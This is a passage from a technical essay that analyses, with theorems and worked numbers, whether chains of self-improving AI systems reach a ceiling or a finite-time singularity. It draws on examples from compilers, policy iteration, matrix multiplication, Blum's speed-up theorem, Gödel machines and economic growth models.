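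But programs can get as close to AIXI's score as you like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, so that everything after step k makes up 2^(−k) of the total. A program can store AIXI's first k actions in a table, with an entry for every possible experience, and take any actions afterwards. Its score is then within 2^(−k) of AIXI's. If the environment has four possible responses at each step, a table for 10 steps has about 350,000 entries and gets within 0.001, while a table for 20 steps has about 370 billion entries and gets within a millionth. These tables all exist, but no single program could produce all of them, because it could then compute AIXI.

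For every agent that a computer can run, there is a better one that a computer can also run, but all of them score below AIXI. The proof doesn't show that any of these agents could build a better one. The proof also holds only if the future is unlimited. If only a fixed number of steps count, there are finitely many ways to behave during them, and a program that stores the best one can't be beaten.

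The ceiling again depends on the scale. If M is AIXI's score and Υ is another agent's, then 1/(M − Υ) ranks the computable agents in the same order as Υ and has no upper bound. The original scale is still meaningful, because M − Υ is an amount of expected reward. But an agent can score very close to M and still fail completely at something important, because an environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of only about one in a billion.

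### Better at what?

Choosing a different reference machine changes the weights of the environments, so it can change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter prove that without this restriction, there are reference machines under which an AIXI designed for another machine scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Under another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing is almost the best possible.

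These results depend on giving great weight to contrived environments, such as one where a single wrong action ends all future reward. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but found no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. We therefore can't do without weights by defining a better successor this way. If a successor does better than its builder somewhere, it must at some point act differently. Some environment leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever for the builder's action and nothing for the successor's.

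The claim that every AI can build a better one therefore always depends on a choice of which environments count, and how much. We can ask whether some generation will prove a particular theorem without making that choice.

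## How the time per generation changes the result

A chain's ceiling depends on how capable its members are, not on when they appear. If the same AIs arrived ten times as fast, they would reach the same levels in a tenth of the time, and the ceiling would stay the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the speed alone could be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade's progress.

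To find out how fast a chain rises, we need the *generation time* T(n), the time it takes to go around the loop from generation n − 1 to generation n. Generation n is then complete at the date

t(n) = T(1) + T(2) + ... + T(n).

If the generation times shrink quickly enough, the dates when new generations arrive also have an upper limit. With times of 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a single year.

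### Ord's theorem

A chain has a *finite-time singularity* if it passes every level of capability before some fixed date. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The gains have an infinite sum.

He calls the first the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The second is the boundlessness condition.

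To prove the theorem, suppose that the gains have an infinite sum and the generation times have a finite sum, t*. For any level you choose, some generation exceeds it, and that generation is complete before t*. So the chain passes every level before t*. Now suppose that one of these conditions fails. If the gains have a finite sum, the chain has a ceiling, however fast it runs. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date. The most capable of them has a finite capability, so the chain hasn't passed every level by then.

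The theorem assumes unlimited gains and does not prove them. Someone who thinks AI has a ceiling can accept every line of the proof, and even infinitely many generations in a year would not take such a chain past its ceiling. The second of these four chains, all starting from 0, is an example:

| Gain at generation n | Time for generation n, in years | Ceiling | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−n) | 1 | 1 | at 0.999 after 10 years, never reaches 1 |
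| 2^(−n) | 2^(−n) | 1 | gets as close as you like to 1 before the first year ends |
| 1 | 1 | none | at 1,000 after 1,000 years |
| 1/n | 1/n² | none | passes every level before about 1.645 years |

Only the last chain has a singularity, even though its gains shrink and the third chain's don't. Nearly all of its rise comes at the end. It passes 10 about 43 minutes before the final date and 100 about 2 × 10^(−36) seconds before it. No physical process could build AIs at that rate.

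Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as Ord shows with two examples. In the first, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability is above 10^619 after four generations, which take about two years. But the generation times have an infinite sum, so there is no singularity. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This chain has a singularity after about 100.6 years, yet its capability is only about 516 after 100 years. Knowing that a chain has a singularity is therefore little help in judging which chain is more capable at any date before it.

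### Solomonoff's doublings

The best-known example of shrinking generation times comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In the simplified version that Ord gives, AI researchers do the work that doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers themselves then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

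2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4.

After n doublings, 4/2^n years remain. After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast and about a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast and two minutes remain. Every doubling finishes before the four years are up.

Solomonoff's own model was less tidy. He let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His equations are

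dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c.

The constant makes x double every four years when c is 1, and every two years when c is 2. Solomonoff imagined a time when 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million, with spending of $10 million a year, which makes R 0.1. Then c becomes infinite after about 11 years. It passes 10 about 14 months before that point and 100 about six weeks before it. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely.

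Yudkowsky used the four-year version in 1996. Hanson (1996) replied on the same mailing list that computer power is not the same as being smart, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two years of the researchers' own, sped-up time. A second objection is that each doubling may take more work than the last, which can break the Zeno condition. If each takes 50% more work, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years. If each takes twice as much work, every doubling takes two years and there is no singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) later called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible forecast, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

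### A least possible generation time

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, the generation times add up to infinity and a singularity is impossible. If the minimum is a week, for example, at most 521 generations fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount. Larger gains don't change this. If each generation adds the square of its builder's capability, a chain that starts at 1 runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date.

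It's easy to miss this if you look only at the *doubling time*, which is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in each generation. In the chain just described, each generation takes a year and the step from 42 to 1,806 is about 5.4 doublings, so the doubling time is a little over two months. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays the same.

A minimum generation time may still make little practical difference. Chalmers imagines machines that each take two years of their own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. As in the four-year series, infinitely many generations would be complete within four years. Intelligence would rise 100-fold after 49 generations, less than a millionth of a second before the four years were up. With a minimum of a week per generation, the 100-fold rise would take about 4.8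 years, and with a minimum of three months, 15 years. So even a very short minimum rules out infinite capability, but only a much longer one delays superintelligence by a decade.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that training time would not stop progress from accelerating once AI does all the research. It reports that training a leading AI model took roughly three months in March 2025, when new frontier models were one to two years apart. It assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a sixth doubling is needed, which developers use to halve the training time instead of making the model more capable. This works only if they can spread training over enough chips at once.

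In a simple simulation, Forethought found that software efficiency became infinite after about 5 months if the AI was not retrained and about 16 months if it was. Efficiency still becomes infinite with retraining because the simulation retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum duration for a training run. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point, which would keep efficiency finite, though progress could still accelerate for a long time.

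The time per generation also depends on which improvement loop is measured. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to seconds, for an AI that rewrites its own scaffold (the software that connects a model to tools and instructions). The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the rest stays fixed. A loop that takes seconds is therefore weak evidence that the whole process could run that fast.

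### Equations in continuous time

Many models of AI progress have singularities because they leave out the generation time. They use an equation of the form

dA/dt = f(A),

in which any rise in capability A speeds up research immediately. If f is always positive, there is a singularity exactly when the integral of 1/f(A), which gives the time the climb takes, stays finite all the way up from the starting level A₀:

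∫ dA/f(A) < ∞, from A₀ to infinity.

With f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, the integral is 1, so capability becomes infinite after one year. This singularity requires the gains to compound infinitely often. If improvements take effect only ten times a year, capability is about 6.1 after a year, and if they take effect once, it is 2. Adding a fixed delay to the continuous equation also removes the singularity, because growth during each delay period then depends only on capability levels reached before that period began.

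For power laws, f(A) = kA^r, the test gives a singularity whenever the *returns parameter* r is above 1. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough. He found that with k = 1 and a start at 1, the singularity comes at time 1/(r − 1). That is 1 for r = 2 and 100 for r = 1.01, so a tiny excess over 1 still produces a singularity, but a distant one. Jafari and colleagues prove a more general bound. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

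I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)).

For I(0) = 1, a = 0.1 per year and p = 2, that is ten years.

In these power-law models, anything faster than exponential growth leads to a singularity. That isn't true in general. Take f(A) = A log A, with a starting level above 1. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

With f(A) = A log A, capability grows as a double exponential. Starting from e, about 2.7, it is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. It passes 10^100 after about 5.4 years, but takes about 231 years to reach a number with 10^100 digits. If we square the logarithm, so that f(A) = A(log A)², capability again becomes infinite in a finite time.

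Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to higher powers of A because it avoids a singularity. In continuous time, only a narrow range of growth is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, and A log A falls within it. But if there is a minimum time per generation, no growth faster than exponential reaches a singularity.

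A singularity in a fitted equation can therefore mean that the equation leaves something out. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted an equation with a singularity to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. It gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, though according to *Time* he didn't believe this would happen. *End of the world in 2026?* compares the curve with later data and finds that the population stopped following it around 2000. The population could never have become infinite by 2026, because each generation takes years to grow up and can have only so many children.

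It is also hard to tell from data whether a singularity is coming. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p, the power in their bound, from records of AI progress. Ord objects that such an estimate covers a limited range, while the integral depends on f at every higher level. He regards a value above 1 as limited evidence for explosive growth. Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30% and so on, it would rise roughly like e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations need not lead to sustained acceleration, and recommends studying them together with the time and resources each generation takes.

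### The phases of an explosion

If there is a limit on generation time and another on capability, an explosion can slow down in two separate ways. Ord thinks it might go through four phases, assuming that each generation improves capability by the same percentage until the ceiling is near:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
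3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each generation is 20% more capable than the last. At first a generation takes a year, so capability grows 20% a year. Then AI begins to speed up development, and each generation takes 10% less time than the one before. If this speedup had no limit, infinitely many generations would be complete within ten years. But suppose no generation can take less than a month. The chain reaches that minimum after 24 generations and about 9.2 years, when capability is about 80 times its starting level. From then on, each year brings 12 generations and multiplies capability by about 8.9, until the ceiling begins to reduce the gains.

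If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the faster exponential could last about four years. If it is only 50 times the starting level, capability would level off while the generation time was still falling, and the third phase would never happen. The order of the phases therefore depends on which limit AI reaches first.

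## What is proved about programs that improve or build other programs

Computer scientists have studied several processes in which programs improve or build other programs. All are much simpler than AI development, and for some of them they have proved where the process ends. Some processes reach the best program, some stop before reaching it, and for others no best program exists.

### A compiler that compiles itself

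A *compiler* translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, which a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the machine code faster, for instance by leaving out calculations whose results the program never uses. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code.

Suppose programmers have written the source code of a new optimising compiler, but their only working compiler is an old one that doesn't optimise. They can proceed in passes:

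1. The old compiler translates the new source code into a program B1. B1 produces fast machine code but is slow itself, because the old compiler didn't optimise it. Say it needs 100 seconds to compile the new source code.
2. B1 compiles the new source code and produces B2, which does the same job as B1 in 60 seconds.
3. B2 compiles the new source code and produces an exact copy of itself.

Nothing changes after the second pass, because B1 and B2 are translations of the same source code. If both translations are correct, the two programs give the same output for the same input, even if they run at different speeds. Given the compiler's source code, B1 outputs B2, so B2 must also output B2. B2 is therefore a fixed point, and the chain reaches it exactly instead of only approaching it.

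The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, rely on this as a test. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a full build compiles GCC three times, first with the compiler already on the computer and then twice with the GCC from the previous stage. The last two builds should give the same results, except in a few files such as those that hold checksums, and the command "make compare" checks whether they do. In *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories*, an exchange on GCC's help mailing list, a user asks about compiling three times without this comparison and is told that the third stage is then useless, since the only reason to run it is to confirm that it changes nothing.

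The proof assumes that a compiler's output depends only on the source code. This assumption fails for a compiler that searches for improvements until a time limit runs out. B2 is faster than B1, so it completes more of the search in the same time, and the next build may be even better.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a similar loop whose gains take a little longer to disappear. A program that optimises source code for speed works on its own code and becomes perhaps 20% more efficient. A second pass adds 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. If each pass works on the code the last one produced, a later pass can find something an earlier one missed.

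Even so, a loop like this can't make a program faster forever on a fixed test. A program takes a whole number of steps, so one that needs a million steps can be followed by at most 999,999 successors that each need fewer steps than the one before.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) argues against an intelligence explosion, using the example of a compiler that gains speed by compiling itself and then gains nothing from further rounds. The example refutes the idea that running a program on itself is enough for endless improvement, but it leaves out programs that invent new optimisations. The compiler stops gaining speed because its source code contains the same optimisations every time. When GCC's developers add another one, the compiler gains speed once more and then stops again. An AI that could do the developers'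 work would change the source code at every generation. Chiang does accept that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation as a whole, and *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, mostly agrees with him on this.

### An endless chain of better compilers

A program that keeps producing new optimisations is easy to write if they don't have to be useful. For any compiler C that always finishes and never changes what a program does, we can write a program p that compiles its own source code with C and checks the result. (There is a standard technique for giving a program access to its own source code.) If the result is a single instruction that jumps to itself, the shortest possible endless loop, p stops. Otherwise p runs forever and does nothing.

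If C translated p into the one-instruction endless loop, p would stop but its translation would not. C never changes what a program does, so it must translate p into something longer. But then p runs forever, so the loop would have been a correct and shorter translation. We can therefore build a compiler C′ that translates p into the loop and treats all other programs as C does. C′ is better than C on p and exactly as good on everything else.

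The construction is mechanical, so a program can apply it to C′, then to the result, and so on indefinitely. No best compiler exists, which computer scientists jokingly call the full employment theorem for compiler writers. The compilers improve without limit if they are measured by how many programs they shorten as far as possible in this way. But each gain affects only one useless program, so users would notice no difference between the first compiler and the millionth.

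### Policy iteration

The self-compiling compiler stops at a fixed point, which doesn't have to be a good compiler. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard described in 1960, also stops after finitely many steps, but always at the best possible result.

It applies to decisions in a world with a finite number of states, each with a finite number of actions. Each action brings a reward and leads to a next state, possibly by chance. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state. Its value V_π(s) is the expected total reward from following π from state s onward, where later rewards count for less. In the example below, each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards.

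The *policy improvement theorem* compares π with another policy σ. If

Q_π(s, σ(s)) ≥ V_π(s) for every state s,

then V_σ(s) ≥ V_π(s) for every state s. The condition means that following σ for one step and π afterwards is never worse than following π throughout. Applying it again at the second step shows that two steps of σ are no worse than one, and so on for any number of steps. Whatever happens after step m counts for only 0.9^m as much, so following σ forever is no worse either. If the inequality is strict in some state, σ is strictly better there.

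Policy iteration calculates the values of the current policy, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats. Suppose there are two states, A and B. Staying in A earns 1 per step, staying in B earns 2, and moving between them earns nothing. Start with a policy that stays in A and leaves B:

| Policy | Value of A | Value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, leave B | 10 | 9 | stay in B: 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 |
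| Stay in A, stay in B | 10 | 20 | leave A: 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Leave A, stay in B | 18 | 20 | none |

Under the first policy, leaving A was worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it would have been a mistake. It becomes an improvement once the policy makes better use of B, so one improvement can make another possible. But there are only four policies, and none can occur twice because each is better than the last, so there can be at most three improvements. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 policies and at most 1,023 improvements.

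If no state has an action better than the one π chooses, π is optimal. For any other policy σ, Q_π(s, σ(s)) is then at most V_π(s) in every state, and the same proof with the inequality reversed shows that σ is no better than π in any state. So policy iteration can't stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Both halves of this result depend on their assumptions. With infinitely many possible actions, it may be possible to improve every policy, so that none is best. On fixed hardware there are only finitely many programs, so a chain of strictly better ones must stop, as policy iteration does, but not necessarily at the best program. Policy iteration stops at the best policy because its test finds an improvement whenever one exists, and an AI looking for a better successor may have no such test. Policy iteration also uses the same procedure throughout,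 so finding a better policy doesn't make it any better at improving policies.

### How low the matrix exponent can go

Matrix multiplication has a best possible exponent, which is a limit that the methods approach. Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and multiplied the two matrices with seven block multiplications, instead of the eight that the school method needs. The same trick then works on the blocks, and on their blocks. In general, a method that multiplies k × k matrices with r multiplications has the exponent log r / log k, which is log₂7 for Strassen's method.

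The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, so no exponent can be below 2. Until November 2026 nobody could prove a stronger lower bound on the exponent. Maier explains that the best lower bounds were of the form 2.5n², which is larger than n² only by a constant factor.

The exact value of ω, the greatest lower bound of the exponents, is unknown, but supposing it were 9/4 shows what the theorem of Coppersmith and Winograd implies. To multiply 16 × 16 matrices, the school method takes 4,096 multiplications and Strassen's method takes 2,401. A method that took exactly 512 would have an exponent of 9/4. The theorem would exclude this, so any method of this kind would need at least 513. At every other size, too, each fixed method would have an exponent above 9/4.

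Their result concerns a single method for matrices of a fixed size, applied repeatedly to blocks. A program could instead switch to better and better methods as the matrices grow, finding them by exhaustive search if necessary. Its exponent would then be 9/4 in the usual sense: for every positive ε, the running time is below n^(9/4 + ε) once the matrices are large enough. *the meaning of omega* (2011) points out that there might still be no algorithm with a running time proportional to n^ω itself. So whether any program reaches the limit depends on whether one program may contain the whole infinite series of improvements.

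Shrinking gains can be misleading, as the history of the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent shows. Coppersmith and Winograd reached about 2.3755 in 1990. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) says that more than three decades of refinements to their approach, the laser method, changed only the third decimal place. The last of these refinements involved AI. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177, using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for developing algorithms, to improve the optimisation procedure. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.0000178.

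A curve fitted to these results would have levelled off near 2.371. But in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a bound below 2.258 and, on 2 October, a proof of a bound of 9/4. The second bound is about 0.121 below the laser method's best result, a drop nearly 7,000 times the size of that last refinement.

The levelling off came from a limit of the method. In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that a broad version of the laser method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's construction, could never bring the bound below 2.3078. Li traces the breakthrough to a step that earlier researchers had wanted to use but couldn't justify. In a construction that Strassen published in 1987, the same index behaves like a row number in one part and a column number in another, so the parts don't combine into one large matrix multiplication. The laser method avoids this problem by discarding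 some of the structure. The new proofs show how to combine the parts with an overhead that becomes negligible for large matrices. Using this step once on Strassen's construction lowers its bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is better than any bound the laser method later achieved.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the new method's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. That result covered only this method, so a different one might still have gone lower, just as this one went below 2.371. OpenAI's proof in November showed that no algorithm can go below 9/4. As Maier describes the argument, a faster algorithm would make it possible to compress certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, below a size they are known to need. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version of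 the proof, and it passed two independent checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). Aaronson found the lower bound even more surprising than the value, because he had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

A program with a better exponent also isn't always better in practice. Lower exponents have so far come with much larger constant factors, and according to *the meaning of omega*, Strassen's relatively simple algorithm was apparently the only one in wide use.

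### Functions with no fastest program

Matrix multiplication methods can always improve, but by less and less as their exponents approach 9/4. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some functions the improvements stay enormous. By his *speed-up theorem*, for any computable amount of speed-up, such as from 2^t steps to t steps, there is a function f whose only values are 0 and 1 and which can always be computed faster. For every program that computes f, another does so faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. In this example, where the first program takes 2^1000 steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The second program can be improved in the same way, so f has no fastest program.

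To construct f, Blum numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on and uses a function h that grows extremely fast. He goes through the inputs n in order and chooses the values of f so that every program i that finishes within h(n − i) steps on infinitely many inputs n gives the wrong value for at least one input. Any program i that computes f must therefore take more than h(n − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs n.

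A straightforward program for f has to keep track of which programs the construction has already ruled out. For the first k programs this information is finite, so a program can store it in a table instead of computing it. It then needs only slightly more than h(n − k) steps. If k is a little larger than i, this program is far faster than program i, because h grows so quickly. Larger tables give an endless sequence of faster programs.

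Finding the right table is difficult because a program that the construction has not yet ruled out may be ruled out later or never, and no general method can determine which. In 1971 Blum proved that, for any computable function, no mechanical procedure turns every program for it into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. So a much better program always exists for f, but no single procedure can always build it from the program at hand. Claim 1, that a better system is possible for every system, is true here, but the corresponding version of claim 2, that every system can build a better one, is not guaranteed.

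The speed-ups also start at larger and larger inputs. On any one input, running time is a positive whole number and can't fall forever, so only finitely many of the endless improvements can help with it. Someone who needed f only for inputs up to a million could store the answers in a table and would need no further improvements. Blum also designed his functions to allow endless speed-up, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this of the problems AI researchers work on.

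### A program that is nearly as fast as any other

For problems where a computer can quickly check an answer, such as finding the factors of a number, there is a program that no other program can beat in speed by more than a constant factor. Leonid Levin described this program, called *universal search*, in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks everything they output. A program b bits long gets about 2^(−b) of the running time.

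If some 100-bit program solves a problem in t steps, including the check, universal search solves it in about 2^100 × t steps. The factor 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30, is the same for easy and hard instances. Blum's kind of speed-up is therefore impossible for these problems, since it would require a program that is eventually faster than universal search by more than any constant factor. This limit doesn't apply to Blum's functions because there is no quick way to check whether 0 or 1 is the right answer.

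Universal search is already optimal if constant factors are ignored, so a chain of programs that started with it could not improve by that standard. A proof of this kind may still leave room for all the improvement that matters in practice, because making a program 10^30 times as fast would turn a useless program into an excellent one. Yampolskiy describes universal search as optimal in theory and infeasible in practice.

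In 2002 Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to 5. His program works on any well-defined problem, even if answers are hard to check. It searches through proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit, while running the most promising one found so far. It takes at most five times as long as the best of these programs, plus some extra time. Part of that extra time is a fixed amount for the search, which doesn't depend on the input but can be astronomically large.

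Hutter's program is compatible with Blum's theorem because it only considers programs that have the necessary proofs. If we give it one of Blum's functions, some other program is still vastly faster. But that program can't have both a proof of correctness and a proof of a sufficiently good, easily calculated time limit, or Hutter's program would find it and come within a factor of about five.

### Gödel machines

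The same limitation affects a program that uses proofs to rewrite itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, in 2003. One part works on the machine's task while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which measures success. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would increase its expected utility, it makes that rewrite. It can replace any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

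The proof has to show that switching to the new version now is better than keeping the old one and continuing to search for a better rewrite. So if the axioms are true, the machine never switches when continuing to search has the better expected result. Schmidhuber proved that each rewrite is optimal in this sense, but he did not prove that the machine will keep finding rewrites, or that the last one leaves it as good as it could be.

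The machine can miss an improvement because the proof is too long to find in time, or because no proof exists. Suppose it regularly runs a test that would fail only if the machine's axioms contradicted one another. If the axioms are consistent, the test wastes time, and a version of the machine without it would be better. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms of this strength can't prove its own consistency. If the machine needs such a proof to justify dropping the test, it will keep the test forever.

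A related problem appears when a machine has to approve a successor that will act on whatever it proves. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that if the successor uses the same axioms, the original machine would have to prove that everything provable from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that a consistent set of axioms cannot in general prove this about itself. The machine could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions.

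All these obstacles come from requiring proof. A machine that accepted good evidence instead of proof could drop the useless test, at the risk of sometimes making itself worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later experimental system, replaces proofs with tests on programming tasks.

### When a parent outranks its child

John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that machines above a critical size can build machines more complex and more capable than themselves, while those below it build simpler ones. Alexander's idealised setting has no such threshold, and a creator working alone always ranks higher than what it creates.

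Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, which says that a line of organisms can't continue forever unless some of its members have more than one parent. The law was inspired by observations of sexual reproduction in species that had seemed asexual.

The result requires the creator to know its creation's code. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* argues that designing a system strongly suggests knowing its code. This is reasonable at the moment of creation, since a company that trains an AI has a complete copy of it, even if nobody understands how it works. The paper also raises the objection that the creator may know the code only at that moment. If the new AI keeps learning from experience its creator never has, the original code no longer determines what it will know.

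Alexander's scale, which the theorem uses, counts everything that a system would ever come to know, however long that takes. On a scale that ignores time, the programmers of a chess program are at least as good as the program, even though they lose to it every time. They know every line of its code, and with unlimited time and paper they could work through it by hand to find each move that it would play. The scale therefore doesn't distinguish between knowledge that takes a second to reach and knowledge that takes a billion years, a difference that matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion.

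The theorem's least realistic assumption for actual AI is that the creator knows its creation is truthful. No developer can establish this about a current language model, and it would usually be false, because these models make mistakes. Without this assumption, the creator can't simply adopt everything its creation would conclude, and the proof fails at that step. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an AI building a more capable one by training it and testing the result. Alexander concludes only that the intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out", "is at least not a foregone conclusion".

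A simpler limit, which doesn't depend on truthfulness, applies to programs that build programs without outside help. Suppose each program in a chain takes no input, uses no randomness, and prints the next program. The code of generation 0 and the number n then fully describe generation n, since anyone could run the chain to produce it. The shortest description of generation n is therefore longer than that of generation 0 by at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant, and after a million generations log₂ n is only about 20. A chain that takes in new data from the world isn't subject to this limit.

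A program with a short description can still have great ability. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would fit on a few pages, though no real computer could finish choosing its first move. A chain of successors could start from that program, with each generation only making it faster.

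## Whether falling returns to AI research imply a ceiling

Economists usually model AI progress with the growth equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability, k is a positive constant, and the *returns parameter* r determines how the speed of progress depends on the capability already reached. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is 0.5, doubling A makes progress only 41% faster, and if r is −1, it halves the speed. Values below 1 count as diminishing returns, and it is tempting to conclude that A must then level off. But A grows without limit for every value of r, even a negative one.

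The speed is positive at every level, so by the positivity condition A reaches each higher level in finite time. For r other than 1, the time from A = 1 to a higher level B is

(B^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1 − r)),

and for r = 1 it is ln(B)/k. With k = 1, the times are:

| r | Time from 1 to 100 | Time from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 5,000 | about 50 million |
| 0 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 180 |
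| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Each further 100-fold rise takes 100^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Falling returns therefore make progress slower, perhaps hopelessly slow, but they don't make it converge to a limit.

The equation can't represent a ceiling unless we add a term, such as the one that turns exponential growth into an S-curve. For example, suppose r = 1.5 and we multiply the speed by 1 − A/1000. Capability then reaches 100 after 1.82 units of time, compared with 1.80 without the ceiling. It passes 999 after about 2.2 units but never reaches 1,000. At that time, a chain with r = −1 and no ceiling has reached only about 2.3, but it passes 1,000 after about 500,000 units of time. So whether progress accelerates or has steeply falling returns doesn't determine whether it has a ceiling.

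### Jones's model with AI researchers

The equation for AI research comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is constant and β is positive, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

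Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, the amount of research labour that a unit of computing power supplies. With a fixed amount of computing power C, research labour is L = CA, and

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

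Many authors use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead. The two numbers are related by

1 + λ − β = 1 + β(λ/β − 1),

so one is above 1 exactly when the other is, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the power is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.4, the power is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.5. A reader who mistook that ratio for the power would expect a 100-fold rise to take 18 units of time, when it takes about 7.6. From here on, r is the power and λ/β is the *returns ratio*.

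The returns ratio, λ/β, is easier to measure. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is δL^λA^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research input, L, equals β times the growth rate of A. During steady progress, the ratio therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. If research input doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, the ratio is 1.5.

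Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the feedback loop "fizzles out" when the ratio is below 1. The percentage growth rate of A dwindles, but its level still has no upper limit in the model.

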